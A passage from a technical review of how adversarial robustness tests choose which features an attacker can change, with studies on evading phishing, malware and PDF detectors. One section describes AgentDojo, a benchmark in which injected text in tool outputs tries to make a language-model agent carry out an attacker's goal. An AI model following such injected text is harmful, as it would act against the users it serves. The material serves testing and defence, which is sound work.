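| 8, mostly infrastructure | Allowed | 0.904 | 2 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Forbidden | 0.904 | 2 | 19% |
| 7, surface only | Allowed | 0.869 | 1 | 0% |

Neither operation stopped any attacks by itself. Dropping 22 features lowered accuracy by six points and left the median at 2, because the attacker could still edit the certificate. In the eight-feature models, the certificate was the first feature edited in at least 97% of attacks under the base costs. Forbidding infrastructure upgrades had no effect on the full model, whose attackers rarely needed them.

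Together, the two operations left 17% to 19% of sites with no successful attack on the three tree-based models. Successful attacks on the other sites still used a median of 2 features. With the logistic regression, every site still had a successful attack.

The 17% to 19% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Allagan and colleagues explain that the protected sites already had a certificate value of 1, so the attacker could not improve it. But if the certificate was the first edit in at least 97% of the base attacks, at most 3% of sites can have started with that value. For the eight-feature models, the share of sites successfully attacked with a single edit of cost 1 also drops from 28% to 15% between the two schedules, although both schedules assign those edits the same cost. A different sample of sites could explain a small gap, but probably not one this large. The size of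 the effect therefore needs checking, although its direction is not in doubt.

### Other evidence on removing features

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) also found that removing features has mixed effects. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, they tested four ways of reducing the features in a malware dataset, with five kinds of classifier. One of their attacks adds the same number to every feature of every test sample. Against it, all four methods reduced the loss of accuracy for a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. None helped a random forest consistently, and principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations, made a nearest-neighbour classifier much more vulnerable.

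Their measure is the drop in performance under attack with all the features minus the drop with the reduced set. It can be positive even when reduction makes the model worse. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.65 under attack with all the features, and from 0.70 to 0.50 with fewer, the score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, an apparent improvement, yet the reduced model is less accurate both with and without the attack. The attack also uses one perturbation for all samples, so we can learn little from the results about the smallest successful attack on each sample.

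Removal may work better when a defender trains several models on different features. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, letting a random few of the models vote on each input. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 51% without the feature selection and 100% against a single support vector machine. The test used only 600 artificial records with ten features. Random voting also makes attacks harder to find, which doesn't mean that successful attacks have to change more features.

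The choice of which features to remove matters too. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) proposes training a network under worst-case small perturbations so that it discards unstable features. This criterion ignores how much time or money an attacker needs to change a feature. A feature could be stable under small perturbations even if a phisher can switch it from suspicious to legitimate in an afternoon.

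### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues also offer a proposition to explain why the four models have similar costs. Let c be the lowest cost of any single edit. If a share α of the detected sites can each evade detection after one edit of cost c, then at least that share has an MEC of at most c. When α is at least one half, the median MEC is therefore c.

The proof is one step long. If an attack of cost c works on a site, the minimum cost of a successful attack on that site is at most c. The researchers call the proof elementary, and the proposition mostly restates the definition of MEC for a group of sites.

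The proposition also doesn't explain the main result. On the full feature set, c is 1 and α is about 31%, so it guarantees only that at least 31% of sites have an MEC of 1. The median could still be 2 or 10. The proposition explains the result for the surface-only models better, since 62% of sites evade them with one edit of cost 1, so the median is 1.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no classifier can raise this floor without a change in the features or the costs. But α depends on the classifier. A detector that flags every site as phishing would be useless, but it would have an α of zero and no attack would succeed against it. The study doesn't show whether a useful classifier can lower α, because none of its four models was trained against attacks.

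*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how much training can matter. The researchers built detectors for spam links on Twitter from 25 features and assigned a cost category to increasing and to decreasing each feature. For example, lengthening a chain of redirects costs a spammer almost nothing, while renting more servers that resist takedowns is expensive. They then trained decision trees to withstand the changes a spammer could afford.

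They measured the result with an exact search for tree models from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). The cheapest attack cost 10.6 times as much on average, with the same features and the same costs. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, and the share of honest links the detector flagged rose from 0.9% to 4.1%.

This is consistent with the proposition. Chen and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, including counts such as the number of hashtags. The attack treats the rescaled values as continuous, so it can make arbitrarily small changes, and no edit has a minimum price. The phishing features change in whole steps, which may leave less room for improvement. Even so, a phishing detector that required four cheap edits instead of two would double the median without any change to the features or prices.

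### What the measured costs depend on

The costs are the researchers' estimates of effort. Doubling the estimates for surface changes doubled the median to 4, so the original median of 2 is best read as about two days' worth of small changes, not an amount of money. Randomly changing every estimate by up to 20% left the median at 2. Moving the certificate into the semi-domain group raised the median to 3 for the eight-feature model but left it at 2 for the full model, where attackers could make other surface edits instead.

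*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's effort from the number of features it changes and the size of each change relative to how much that feature normally varies. No one has to set the effort for each feature by hand, so this is easier to apply to a new dataset. But it doesn't account for how long a change takes in practice, such as the minutes needed to buy a new domain or the year needed for it to age.

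The phishing search also allows some edits that no attacker could make. It treats all 30 features as having three values, but 22 of them take only two in *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016), a public copy of the dataset. One of these features indicates whether the domain name contains a hyphen. The search can move it from −1 to 0, which counts as a change of 1, even though a domain name either contains a hyphen or doesn't.

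Removing the impossible edits could only raise the MEC. The effect on the main result is probably small, because the three features that dominate attacks on the gradient-boosted trees have a real middle value. The effect could be larger under the strict costs. Domain age has only two values in the dataset, so when an attacker can't raise it to 1, the only edit left is to a value that no site has.

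The one-way rule errs in the opposite direction, because real phishers can also add harmless-looking content or exploit mistakes in the program that computes the features. For sites with a valid attack, the reported cost is therefore an upper bound on the cost to a less restricted phisher. Some sites with no valid attack under the rule might have one without it.

The dataset dates from 2015 and leaves out signals that newer detectors use, such as how closely a page resembles the site it imitates. Phishing sites rarely had security certificates then, but most had them within a few years. A detector trained on current sites would probably rely less on the certificate, so the features that attacks change most often could well be different.

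Ties affect the concentration index but not the MEC. When several attacks on a site have the same cost, the search records only one of them. A single attack can also be counted in two ways, since raising the certificate from −1 to 1 costs 2 whether it takes one edit or two. Allagan and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten random ways of breaking ties, and the index for the top three features had a standard deviation below 0.02. The average over 300 sites is therefore stable, though the attack recorded for any one site might still change. The figure for the first edit is less informative, because an attacker who has to change both the links and the certificate can change them in either order at the same cost.

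A high concentration index also doesn't mean that protecting the top three features would stop most attacks. The index counts only the cheapest attack on each site, and an attacker who can no longer use it may have another at nearly the same cost, as happened when the certificate became more expensive in the full model. Finding every attack would require something like a complete list of contrastive sets and the cost of each.

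## What real attackers change

A phisher edits a web page, not the features that a detector computes from it. Most of the perturbation regions so far have been sets of changes to those features. A single edit to a real page or file can change several features at once, including some that the tester has held fixed.

### Editing an object instead of its features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects, such as apps, files and messages, the problem space. The lists of numbers a model receives make up the feature space. A program turns each object into features, but there is usually no program that turns features back into an object. An attacker who knows which features to change must still find an edit that changes them, keeps the object working, looks believable and survives any clean-up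 the defender applies first.

Such an edit rarely changes only the intended features. To add one function call to an Android app, for example, an attacker may also have to add the call's parameters and the code it depends on, which have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, and write the features of the altered object as

x + δ + η

where δ is the intended change and η is the side effects. The side effects can help or hinder the attacker, who often can't calculate them before making the edit.

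A mutability mask that ignores side effects can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Suppose a linear detector flags an app when its score is above zero, and a malicious app scores 0.4. The tester lets the attack add harmless-looking components but doesn't let it change the app's permissions.

- A component worth −0.5 lowers the score to −0.1, so the masked test reports a successful attack. If the component works only with a new permission worth +0.2, the real app scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it.
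- A component worth −0.3 lowers the score only to 0.1, so the masked test reports no attack. If the component needs a permission worth −0.2, the real app scores −0.1 and escapes.

Both real edits lie outside the masked region because each changes a frozen feature. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the rules that real objects obey. A proof of safety in feature space therefore applies to real objects only if the region covers every feature change a real edit can cause, including side effects. Conversely, a feature-space attack always has a real counterpart if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of feature values, as with the pixels of a digital image.

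The experiments used DREBIN, a linear malware detector that records which components an Android app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of each weight. This limit forces an attacker to change more features, because no single feature can move the score very far.

The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector and added pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones, removing nothing. Excluding apps on which the code-editing software crashed, every malicious app got past both the original detector and Sec-SVM, usually after less than 100 seconds of editing. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the finished apps had much the same overall statistics as those that evaded the original detector. One piece of transplanted code can bring in many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's work.

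### Features that a malicious file needs

An attacker must leave some features alone because the attack depends on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop a malicious file from doing harm. In a PDF that attacks through an embedded script, the entry leading to the script is likely to be conserved, while the author's name is not.

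The study covers four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure by recording which paths between its parts are present, out of 6,087 possible paths for SL2013 and 961 for Hidost. The two versions of PDFRate use 135 features of the file's content and metadata. One uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

The researchers retrained the detectors on examples produced by two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack could change any feature, with a penalty that grew with the size of the change. EvadeML, a realistic attack, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of PDF files, then runs each file on an isolated system to check that it is still malicious. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

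| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack, any feature | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

For the two structural detectors, ordinary feature-space training gave much less protection than training against EvadeML. Restricting the perturbations by holding eight features constant in SL2013 and seven in Hidost during training closed most or all of the gap. One likely reason is that an attack free to change any feature often produces a "malicious" example with the malicious part removed. A detector trained on such examples learns to flag harmless-looking files and to ignore the features that a real attacker has to keep.

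PDFRate didn't need this help, so how much an unrealistic region hurts a detector depends on the features it uses. However, the perfect score of the version with actual values came with lower accuracy on ordinary files than that of the version trained against EvadeML.

An importance ranking would probably not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear version of SL2013 to use only eight features, just three of them were conserved, and the model was easy to evade. Some features help detection only because attackers are careless. For example, an attacker can easily change whether a PDF names an author. Expert judgement was also unreliable. Fixing only the features that involve scripts raised SL2013 to 100% but Hidost to only 53%.

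Conserved features also depend on the program that computes them. The researchers exploited a bug in an implementation of PDFRate to change the computed features of malicious files without breaking the files. A detector that used only conserved features then caught none of them. A detector that used all the features, trained with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%.

Training against one realistic attack did not reliably protect against others. The detectors trained against EvadeML mostly fell to 0% against MalGAN, an attack that adds features typical of harmless files, while those trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. Here MalGAN produced lists of features rather than working PDFs, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could add the corresponding parts to a real file.

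### Training on unrealistic examples

Realistic attacks are often too slow to generate large amounts of training data. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a realistic attack on Windows malware detection took 45.3 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds. The paper therefore tests whether unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, can protect models against realistic attacks in three domains.

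- **Text.** The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms. The unrealistic one changes characters, which produces obvious misspellings.
- **Botnet traffic.** The realistic attack, FENCE, changes records of network traffic while keeping related features consistent. The unrealistic one is PGD.
- **Windows malware.** The realistic attack, AIMED, edits program files and checks that they still run. PGD again supplies the unrealistic examples.

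The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack, in percent, after each kind of training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
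| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnets, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. On the Neris botnet data, PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, while FENCE left most of them unchanged. However, both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. Training against PGD therefore also protected against FENCE's largest change.

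For malware, the two attacks had much less in common. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, while AIMED changed 350 of them in more than half of its examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.39 for malware and at least 0.88 for the text and botnet data they measured. AIMED also moved its examples much further from the originals, so PGD explored a region that was too small as well as in the wrong direction.

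PGD attacked a stand-in neural network because the malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients. This may not explain PGD's result, though, since MoEvA2, a search that needs no gradients, did no better, at 75.8%. All of MoEvA2's examples obeyed the known rules for the features, but it changed almost only the features that count how often each byte value occurs, perhaps because their rules are easier to satisfy. A record can therefore pass every feasibility rule a tester has written and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone edits a real file. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no noticeable difference.

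The 95.2% for realistic training may be optimistic, because the researchers trained and tested that model with the same attack. Such protection can vanish against a different attack, as it did with the PDF detectors. In the text experiments, it carried over to another realistic attack, PWWS, but both attacks replace words with synonyms.

### Evidence from deployed detectors

Even a realistic attack in an experiment reflects a researcher's idea of what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what real attackers do. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare the appearance of web pages with that of known brands' sites.

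In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to review them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, though they couldn't rule it out.

Attackers without gradients can still change the same features. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are simple changes made without knowledge of the model. For an attacker without gradients, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a strategy similar to its gradient attack, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. This weakens the search without changing the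 region of allowed changes. Gradient attacks can therefore be useful in a test even if no real attacker runs them, provided the region is realistic.

The 9,000 pages can show which features some attackers changed, but they leave out the attacks that worked best against the phishing detector. According to *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), the detector flags a page that closely resembles a known brand's site without matching it exactly, passes a page with little resemblance, and sends cases in between to human analysts. The 9,000 pages came from this middle group. A phishing page that hid its resemblance well enough would have passed as harmless, and no analyst would have seen it.

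Phishers also have to fool people, which limits how far they can change a page. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from the same company's detector to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most users easily recognised others as phishing. An attack that gets past the detector by ruining the imitation may therefore help the phisher very little.

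Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, provide much larger and more recent field evidence. They ran most of their seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing sites, collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers often changed the colours or fonts of logos, or left logos out. Some also removed login forms, which certain detectors look for. The cheapest attacks that Allagan and colleagues found mostly altered links and certificates instead, a difference due partly to the different features the detectors use.

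A detector can also miss a phishing site because its reference list is incomplete. Phishpedia, which recognises brands by their logos, caught 74% of the sites that imitated brands it knew. When Ji and colleagues added more versions of those brands' logos to its list, it caught 88%. The missing logos therefore probably explain about half of its original misses. A tester who counted every miss as a deliberate change to a logo would overestimate how often attackers alter logos.

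Another detector, PhishIntention, adds a check for login forms to Phishpedia's basic design. It raised no false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites, while Phishpedia wrongly flagged 16% of them. But on a sample of 4,190 phishing sites, PhishIntention caught 49% and Phishpedia 57%. About half of the sites in that sample had no login page that the check could recognise. The check gave attackers another feature to change.

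These data also miss phishing sites that nobody reported and those that disappeared before Ji and colleagues' program reached them. The researchers started from 15.7 million addresses that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and could open only 6.1 million.

Field evidence also suggests that attackers have to deal with more than the features of a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how an attacker must get past several layers of Facebook's spam detection, some of which use no machine learning. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Ranking attackers by queries alone would make the slower team the greater threat, even if a real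 phisher cared more about time.

Developers can also misjudge which inputs attackers can change. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that its researchers had added harmless content to known malicious programs without affecting what the programs did, and that Cylance's commercial machine-learning antivirus then accepted many of them. A tester who let an attack change only the malicious code would have held fixed the features that made the detector fail.

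### Text that an attacker can write

Language-model agents raise the same problem with text. An agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, files and web pages and acts through tools, such as an email account. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, lets the attacker write only certain parts of what the tools return, such as the body of an email. The attacker cannot change the user's request or the developer's instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and the benchmark separately records how often the agent completes the user's task.

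The features in this user-selected region are passages of text. A low attack success rate gives no evidence about text that the benchmark holds fixed. In a real system, an outsider might be able to write a tool's description or influence notes that the agent saved earlier. Different wording might also succeed more often in the passages that the benchmark lets an attacker change. An agent that ignored everything its tools returned would resist all these attacks but fail most of the user's tasks, so a tester needs to consider the attack success rate together with the task completion rate.

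## How testing tools and published studies choose the region

Many people who test tabular models accept their software's default region. In most of the common tools, that region includes every feature, or every feature of a certain data type, and the perturbations are random noise instead of an attack.

### Defaults in testing software

PiML, a Python toolbox for building and checking tabular models, perturbs every feature unless the user lists specific ones. Its *Robustness* test adds independent random noise to each numerical feature, in proportion to that feature's standard deviation, and records the model's performance over ten repetitions. In one example from the test's guide, the tester perturbs every feature of a bike-rental model, then only two, and the developers expect performance to drop less the second time. They describe a model as robust if its performance barely drops, so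 a user could make almost any model look robust by listing only features that it hardly uses.

PiML also has a "worst" mode, which selects the test inputs with the largest errors (30% of the inputs in the guide's example). It adds the same kind of random noise to those inputs and doesn't search for the worst perturbation.

H2O Model Validation, a commercial tool, offers a similar choice. Its *Settings* guide lists "All" and "Custom selection", but neither option can change date or time columns. A card fraudster can often choose when to pay, so this rule can leave unchanged a feature that a real attacker controls. ValidMind's *RobustnessDiagnosis* test adds noise only to numerical features, so it leaves all categorical features unchanged.

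The Python package SafeAI adds the same amount of noise to every column, whatever its units, and has no setting for choosing features. Noise of 0.1 changes an income recorded in dollars by about ten cents, but it can nearly double an interest rate recorded as 0.12. If the user hasn't rescaled the columns first, the units largely determine which features the test perturbs substantially.

Attack libraries are more flexible, but they also leave the choice to the user. Two PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used Python library, accept a mask, according to release notes copied by PyUp. The Toolbox has a similar option for placing adversarial patches on images, and Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, has one for PGD. Both options are off by default. SafeAI runs its attacks through the Toolbox but doesn't pass a mask, so its users can't restrict the region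 even though the underlying PGD attack allows it.

*Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, considers which features a malware author could change. It describes perturbing all features equally as naive. Its code perturbs only numerical features with a large range, such as file size, and keeps hashes, categories and yes-or-no features fixed.

This rule sorts features by data type, which is only a rough guide to what an attacker controls. The tutorial itself lists yes-or-no features as "possibly perturbable". Freezing a file's hash is also a mistake if the hash is a model input. A malware author can't choose the hash freely, but any edit to the file changes it, so a proof that assumes the hash is unchanged doesn't cover the edited file.

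### How a noise score works

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe a noise test developed at the bank Wells Fargo. For each input i, the tester draws K random perturbations, compares each new prediction ŷᵢₖ with the original prediction ŷᵢ, and computes the input's volatility:

vᵢ = √( Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² / K )

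If the original prediction is 0.20 and four perturbed predictions are 0.20, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.21, the volatility is about 0.019. The model's score is the average volatility over all inputs, and a lower score means a more stable model. The calculation doesn't require the correct answers, because it only compares predictions with each other.

The budget sets the noise as a percentage of each feature's standard deviation. The researchers recommend a small budget, since a useful model should respond to large changes in its inputs. They recommend the score mainly for comparing models, because it has no upper limit.

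One study tested three models that predict whether credit-card customers in Taiwan will default: a linear model, XGBoost and a neural network. The models' robustness ranking depended on which variables the researchers perturbed.

| Variables perturbed | Most stable | Middle | Least stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, 5% budget | Linear model | Neural network | XGBoost |
| Categorical | XGBoost | Linear model | Neural network |
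| Both | Linear model | XGBoost | Neural network |

The neural network relies more than the other models on the three categorical variables (sex, education and marital status), so it ranks last whenever they are perturbed. When only the numerical variables are perturbed, it scores 0.499, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.521. A tester who used ValidMind's numerical-only rule would probably rank XGBoost last. Prakash R and colleagues preferred XGBoost to the network, partly because of the network's sensitivity to the categorical variables.

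They nevertheless warn that perturbing categories is often inappropriate. A category usually marks a whole segment of the population, so a small change to it may not be possible. Changing the season from winter to summer, for example, makes little sense unless the temperature changes too. They made an exception for the Taiwan data because they saw no reason to link the three categories to the numerical variables.

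To keep the changes small, the method measures the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes. In the Taiwan data, 23.5% of customers with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those with only a high-school education and 19.7% of those who attended graduate school. A switch from university to high school therefore counts as smaller than a switch from university to graduate school. The method allows only combinations of categories that appear in the training data.

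One drawback is that the test favours switches between groups with similar default rates. A model that has learned those rates will tend to look stable, even if it reacts strongly to switches the test treats as too large. The method can also give important variables extra weight, which makes them less likely to change. This is the opposite of a top-k test and will usually make the model look more stable.

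### Noise in correlated features

PiML's noise moves each feature independently, which can produce unlikely inputs when features normally move together. Suppose two consecutive credit-card bills have a correlation of 0.95, and both of a customer's bills are average. Among customers with the same first bill, the standard deviation of the second is only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 times its usual value. Raising the second bill by one of its usual standard deviations, while the first stays fixed, therefore puts it 3.2 of these smaller standard deviations above its expected value. If the bills followed a bell curve, fewer than one in 1,000 customers with that first bill would have a second bill that high.

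A top-k region has the same problem if it includes one of the bills and freezes the other. An unlikely record may still be worth trying in a security test because an attacker could submit it, unless the system or a human reviewer would reject it.

The Wells Fargo method can give the noise the same correlations as the data, so that the two bills usually rise or fall together. On the Taiwan data, with a 5% budget, this changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

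| Model | Correlated noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.422 | 0.378 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 |
| XGBoost | 0.521 | 0.456 |

Independent noise made every model look 10% to 15% more stable. Prakash R and colleagues explain that the models rely on several related variables at once. When those variables move in the same direction, their effects add up, whereas independent changes often cancel out.

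Correlated noise can also hide a weakness. Suppose a model's score is this month's bill minus last month's, with both bills rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each bill, and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.95, they nearly cancel and the resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.032. With independent noise, it is 0.14.

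If the tester holds last month's bill fixed and perturbs only this month's, the score varies by 0.10, about three times as much as when correlated noise changes both bills. Perturbing fewer features can therefore make a model look less stable under noise, though it never does so when stability is measured by the restricted distance r(S).

### Finding the unstable variables

Noise tests can also help a tester find which features cause the volatility. Prakash R and colleagues take the inputs with the highest volatility (the top 10% in the Taiwan example) and check which variables have unusual values in that group. They also fit a small decision tree that predicts volatility from the variables. They then perturb one suspect variable at a time and compare the results with a plot of how the model's average prediction changes with that variable.

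The plot helps distinguish two causes of high volatility. If the prediction rises steeply but smoothly, the model may be responding correctly to an important variable, but if the prediction jumps up and down over a short range, the model has probably fitted noise in its training data.

For XGBoost, the variables with high volatility included a monthly bill and a past payment. The bill was among the model's three most important variables, but the payment was not. A test that perturbed only those three would have held the payment fixed and missed the instability it caused.

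This diagnosis can also mislead. The researchers note that a variable can look suspicious only because it is correlated with the real cause. Perturbing one variable at a time would also show no volatility in the redundant alarm.

### Why a top-k test can look complete under noise

The linear model with five heavy and 95 light features shows how much a noise test can overstate the coverage of a top-k region. If every feature gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared weights. The table compares the effect of this noise with the largest change an attacker can cause with an L-infinity budget of 1.

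| Measure | Top 5 | All 100 | Share from the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance under noise | 5.00 | 5.95 | 84% |
| Root-mean-square change under noise | 2.24 | 2.44 | 92% |
| Largest change under attack | 5.0 | 14.5 | 34% |

The Wells Fargo score uses the root-mean-square change, so a tester who perturbed only the top five features would measure 92% of the volatility found by perturbing all 100. But the other 95 features account for almost two thirds of the worst-case effect of an attack, because an attacker's deliberate changes don't cancel out as random ones do.

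The 84% also depends on the noise being independent across features. If the noise in each pair of light features had a correlation of 0.1, and the heavy features stayed independent, the light features would contribute a variance of 9.88 instead of 0.95. The top five would then produce 34% of the total variance. A tester who uses noise to decide which features to leave out should therefore also check the result with correlated noise.

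Prakash R and colleagues suggest that a tester who wants a worst-case measure can record the largest change among the K perturbations instead of the average. That change is still far smaller than the one an attack causes. With noise of 0.1 per feature and 100 random draws, the largest change in this model's output would average about 0.67, compared with 1.45 for an attack that moves each feature by at most 0.1.

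### Which constraints published attacks respect

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models and counted how many dealt with feasibility. Their definition of feasibility covers both whether the attacker can change a feature and whether the changed record is valid.

| Constraint | Considered | Only acknowledged | Not considered |
|---|---|---|---|
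| Feasibility of any kind | 44 | 1 | 8 |
| Features the attacker can't change | 33 | Not counted separately | 20 |
| Valid data types and ranges | 38 | Not counted separately | 15 |
| Relationships between features | 28 | Not counted separately | 25 |

The count of 44 studies in the first row overstates how careful the field is. Eleven of them considered some other aspect of feasibility but not which features the attacker could change. Only 13 of the 53 studies considered all three specific constraints. A study counts as considering a constraint even if it handles it very simply, such as by clipping values to a range.

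These figures describe research on new attacks and are probably a poor guide to routine testing. The reviewers excluded methods based on unguided random perturbations and studies that mainly benchmarked models with existing attacks.

Five of the studies let the attack change only features with low functional impact, to avoid unrealistic changes. These features have little effect on what the malicious traffic or program does, though the model may still rely on them. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that this restriction shrinks the search space and may weaken the attack. The restriction is reasonable if changing the other features would stop the malicious behavior, as with the conserved features of a malicious PDF. If an attacker could change some of them without stopping that behavior, the test will make the model look more robust than it is.

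Other attacks in the review favour changes to less important features. LowProFool, from 2019, penalises changes to the features most closely related to the outcome. Another attack gives larger budgets to features that experts consider less important. Both aim to produce records that look plausible to a human reviewer, who is likely to check the important features first. A top-k test perturbs only the most important features, so it would freeze many of those that such an attacker prefers to change.

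### A recent study without feasibility rules

Ignoring feasibility still affects recent results. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested phishing and network-intrusion detectors on four datasets. Their attacks could change every feature independently by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They measured robustness by averaging accuracy over budgets from zero to that limit.

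The researchers list this independence as a limitation. In records of network traffic, the byte and packet counts constrain each other. If an attack raised the packet count from 10 to 1,000 and left the total at 5,000 bytes, the packets would average 5 bytes each, too small to hold even the header of an ordinary internet packet.

They consider free changes more reasonable for phishing, because phishers build their own pages. But a phisher can only give a feature a value that a real page can have. Rajhans and Khawarev say their 48 phishing features each have two or three values. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, so a change of 0.3 can only move it to an impossible value in between.

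The paper calls its robustness values upper bounds on the difficulty of a realistic attack. Allowing invalid records has the opposite effect, since it can only lower a model's true robust accuracy. However, weak attacks can make the measured accuracy too high. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to each feature, and 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO failed because these small changes usually don't change a tree model's output.

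The accuracy of 0.362 could therefore be lower than the detector's accuracy against a real phisher, because the region includes impossible pages, or higher, because Square Attack used only 150 queries per input and may have missed successful attacks. Without a test restricted to valid pages, the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound.
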